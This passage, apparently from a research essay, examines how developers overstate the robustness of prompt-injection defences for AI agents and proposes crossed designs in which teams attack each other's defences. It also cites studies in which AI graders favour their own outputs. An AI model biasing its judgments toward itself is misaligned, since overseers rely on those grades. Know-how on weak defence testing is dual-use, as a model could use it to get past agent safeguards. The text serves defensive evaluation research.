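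A loose judge therefore cannot explain much of the gap for PIGuard or Meta-SecAlign. It could explain more of the gap for RPO and Circuit Breakers, where success depends on the content of the model's reply.

### An experiment that would isolate allegiance

In a proper test of allegiance bias, several teams that had each built a defence would attack every defence, including their own. They would have the same code, documentation and scenarios, and the same number of hours and queries. A program that none of them had written would judge which attacks succeeded, and the organisers would publish every result.

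Suppose two teams took part and got these invented success rates. Team A breaks its own defence in 15% of scenarios and Team B's in 35%. Team B breaks its own in 45% and Team A's in 65%. The outsider does 50 points better than the developer against Team A's defence, but 10 points worse against Team B's. These results conflict because Team B is better at attacking. On average, the teams succeed 30% of the time against their own defences and 50% of the time against each other's. Each team and each defence appears once in each average, so differences in the teams' skill and the defences' strength cancel out, leaving a gap of 20 points.

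The 20 points would still reflect more than allegiance. Developers know their own designs best, which should help them break their own defences and could hide some of the bias. The organisers could reduce this advantage by giving outsiders time to question the developers. They could also recruit attackers with no defence of their own and promise a randomly chosen half a bonus if the defence survives, and the other half a bonus if it is broken. That would measure the effect of a stake in the outcome, but not the effect of believing in an idea for years.

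Equal budgets also prevent teams from deciding when to stop, and most of the bias may lie in that decision. The experiment would therefore need a second round in which each team stops when it likes. Any increase in the gap in that round would be the part of the bias that comes from choosing when to stop.

An experiment in which each of k teams attacks its own defence and every other team's would have to be large. The standard error of the difference between results on own and other defences is σ / √(k − 1), where σ is the random variation remaining in each result. Breaks tend to be all or nothing, so σ could easily be 40 points. Seventeen teams would then have to carry out 289 separate attacks to get a standard error of 10 points, which is barely enough to detect a 20-point effect.

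Researchers have used the same design on AI graders. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven AI models each graded conversations produced by all eleven. After the researchers adjusted for each grader's general leniency and each model's general ability, all eleven models favoured themselves, by 2.6 percentage points on average. The most and least lenient graders were 32 points apart, so which model did the grading mattered far more than whether it was grading itself. *OPOR-Bench* (2025) compared only two models and found almost no self-preference. One scored its own reports 0.03 points higher than the other model's, and the other scored its own 0.02 points lower. By comparison, their average scores differed by 0.40 points.

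These results come from programs grading text, so the numbers cannot be applied to people attacking their own defences. They show that the calculation works, and that an uncrossed comparison could make a lenient grader look biased.

Parts of the design have been tried for agent defences. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports on a public contest in which outsiders attacked several defences in the same simulated email system, and Nasr and colleagues ran a similar contest on AgentDojo. The defences' developers would have to enter on the same terms to complete the comparison. Ma and colleagues ran one attack program against ten defences, including three that members of the team had helped to build, but a test by a single team cannot show how much of the result comes from that team's skill. Medicine comes closer to the design, with trials in which competing groups each test the same two treatments, their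 own and their rival's. Those trials mostly favoured the treatment of the group running them, although each group could choose its own doses and patients.

Developers can get some of the benefit without rivals by fixing their stopping rule and success criterion in advance. Gringras publicly registered his main study before running it and hid the test conditions from the scorers. Claude Opus 4.6 had built most of his test program and was also one of the six models under test. He disclosed this, repeated the main analysis without Opus, and asked for an independent team to redo the study with a program built by a different model. A team testing its own agent defence could do all of these things.

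### Reading a developer's own figure

No single correction turns a developer's figure into the true one. Subtracting the same amount from every figure would have failed for a quarter of the image classifiers, and the gaps for language-model defences vary even more. Readers can better judge a figure by how much testing it is based on.

The effort model gives a rough idea of why. Suppose a reader believes that 90% of new filters have weaknesses that each attack idea has a 10% chance of finding, and the other 10% have none. If the developers tried five ideas and all failed, the chance that the filter is weak falls only from 90% to 84%. After 50 failures, it falls to about 4%. Only ideas tried on the final version should count, because the developers will have fixed whatever earlier ideas broke. The calculation also assumes that the ideas were competent and different from one another, and few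 papers contain enough detail to check this.

If an attack also fails against an undefended agent, as AgentDojo's static attack did on GPT-5 Mini, a 0% attack success rate with a filter is no evidence that the filter works. A tailored attack that succeeds less often than a generic one is also a sign of a weak test. If a paper gives several attack success rates, the highest is the one to use, provided that the judge was reliable.

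If nobody has tried an adaptive attack on a defence, the entry for its adaptive robustness should be blank. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to AI evaluation in general, marking a property that has no suitable test as not applicable instead of giving it a zero. But readers tend to treat a 0% success rate for static attacks as if it measured adaptive robustness.

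An independent tester's figure deserves the same questions, since Claude Opus 5 looked far safer against Gray Swan's older attacker than against its newer one. A developer who describes 50 serious attempts to break a defence is a better source than an independent laboratory that ran one standard attack.
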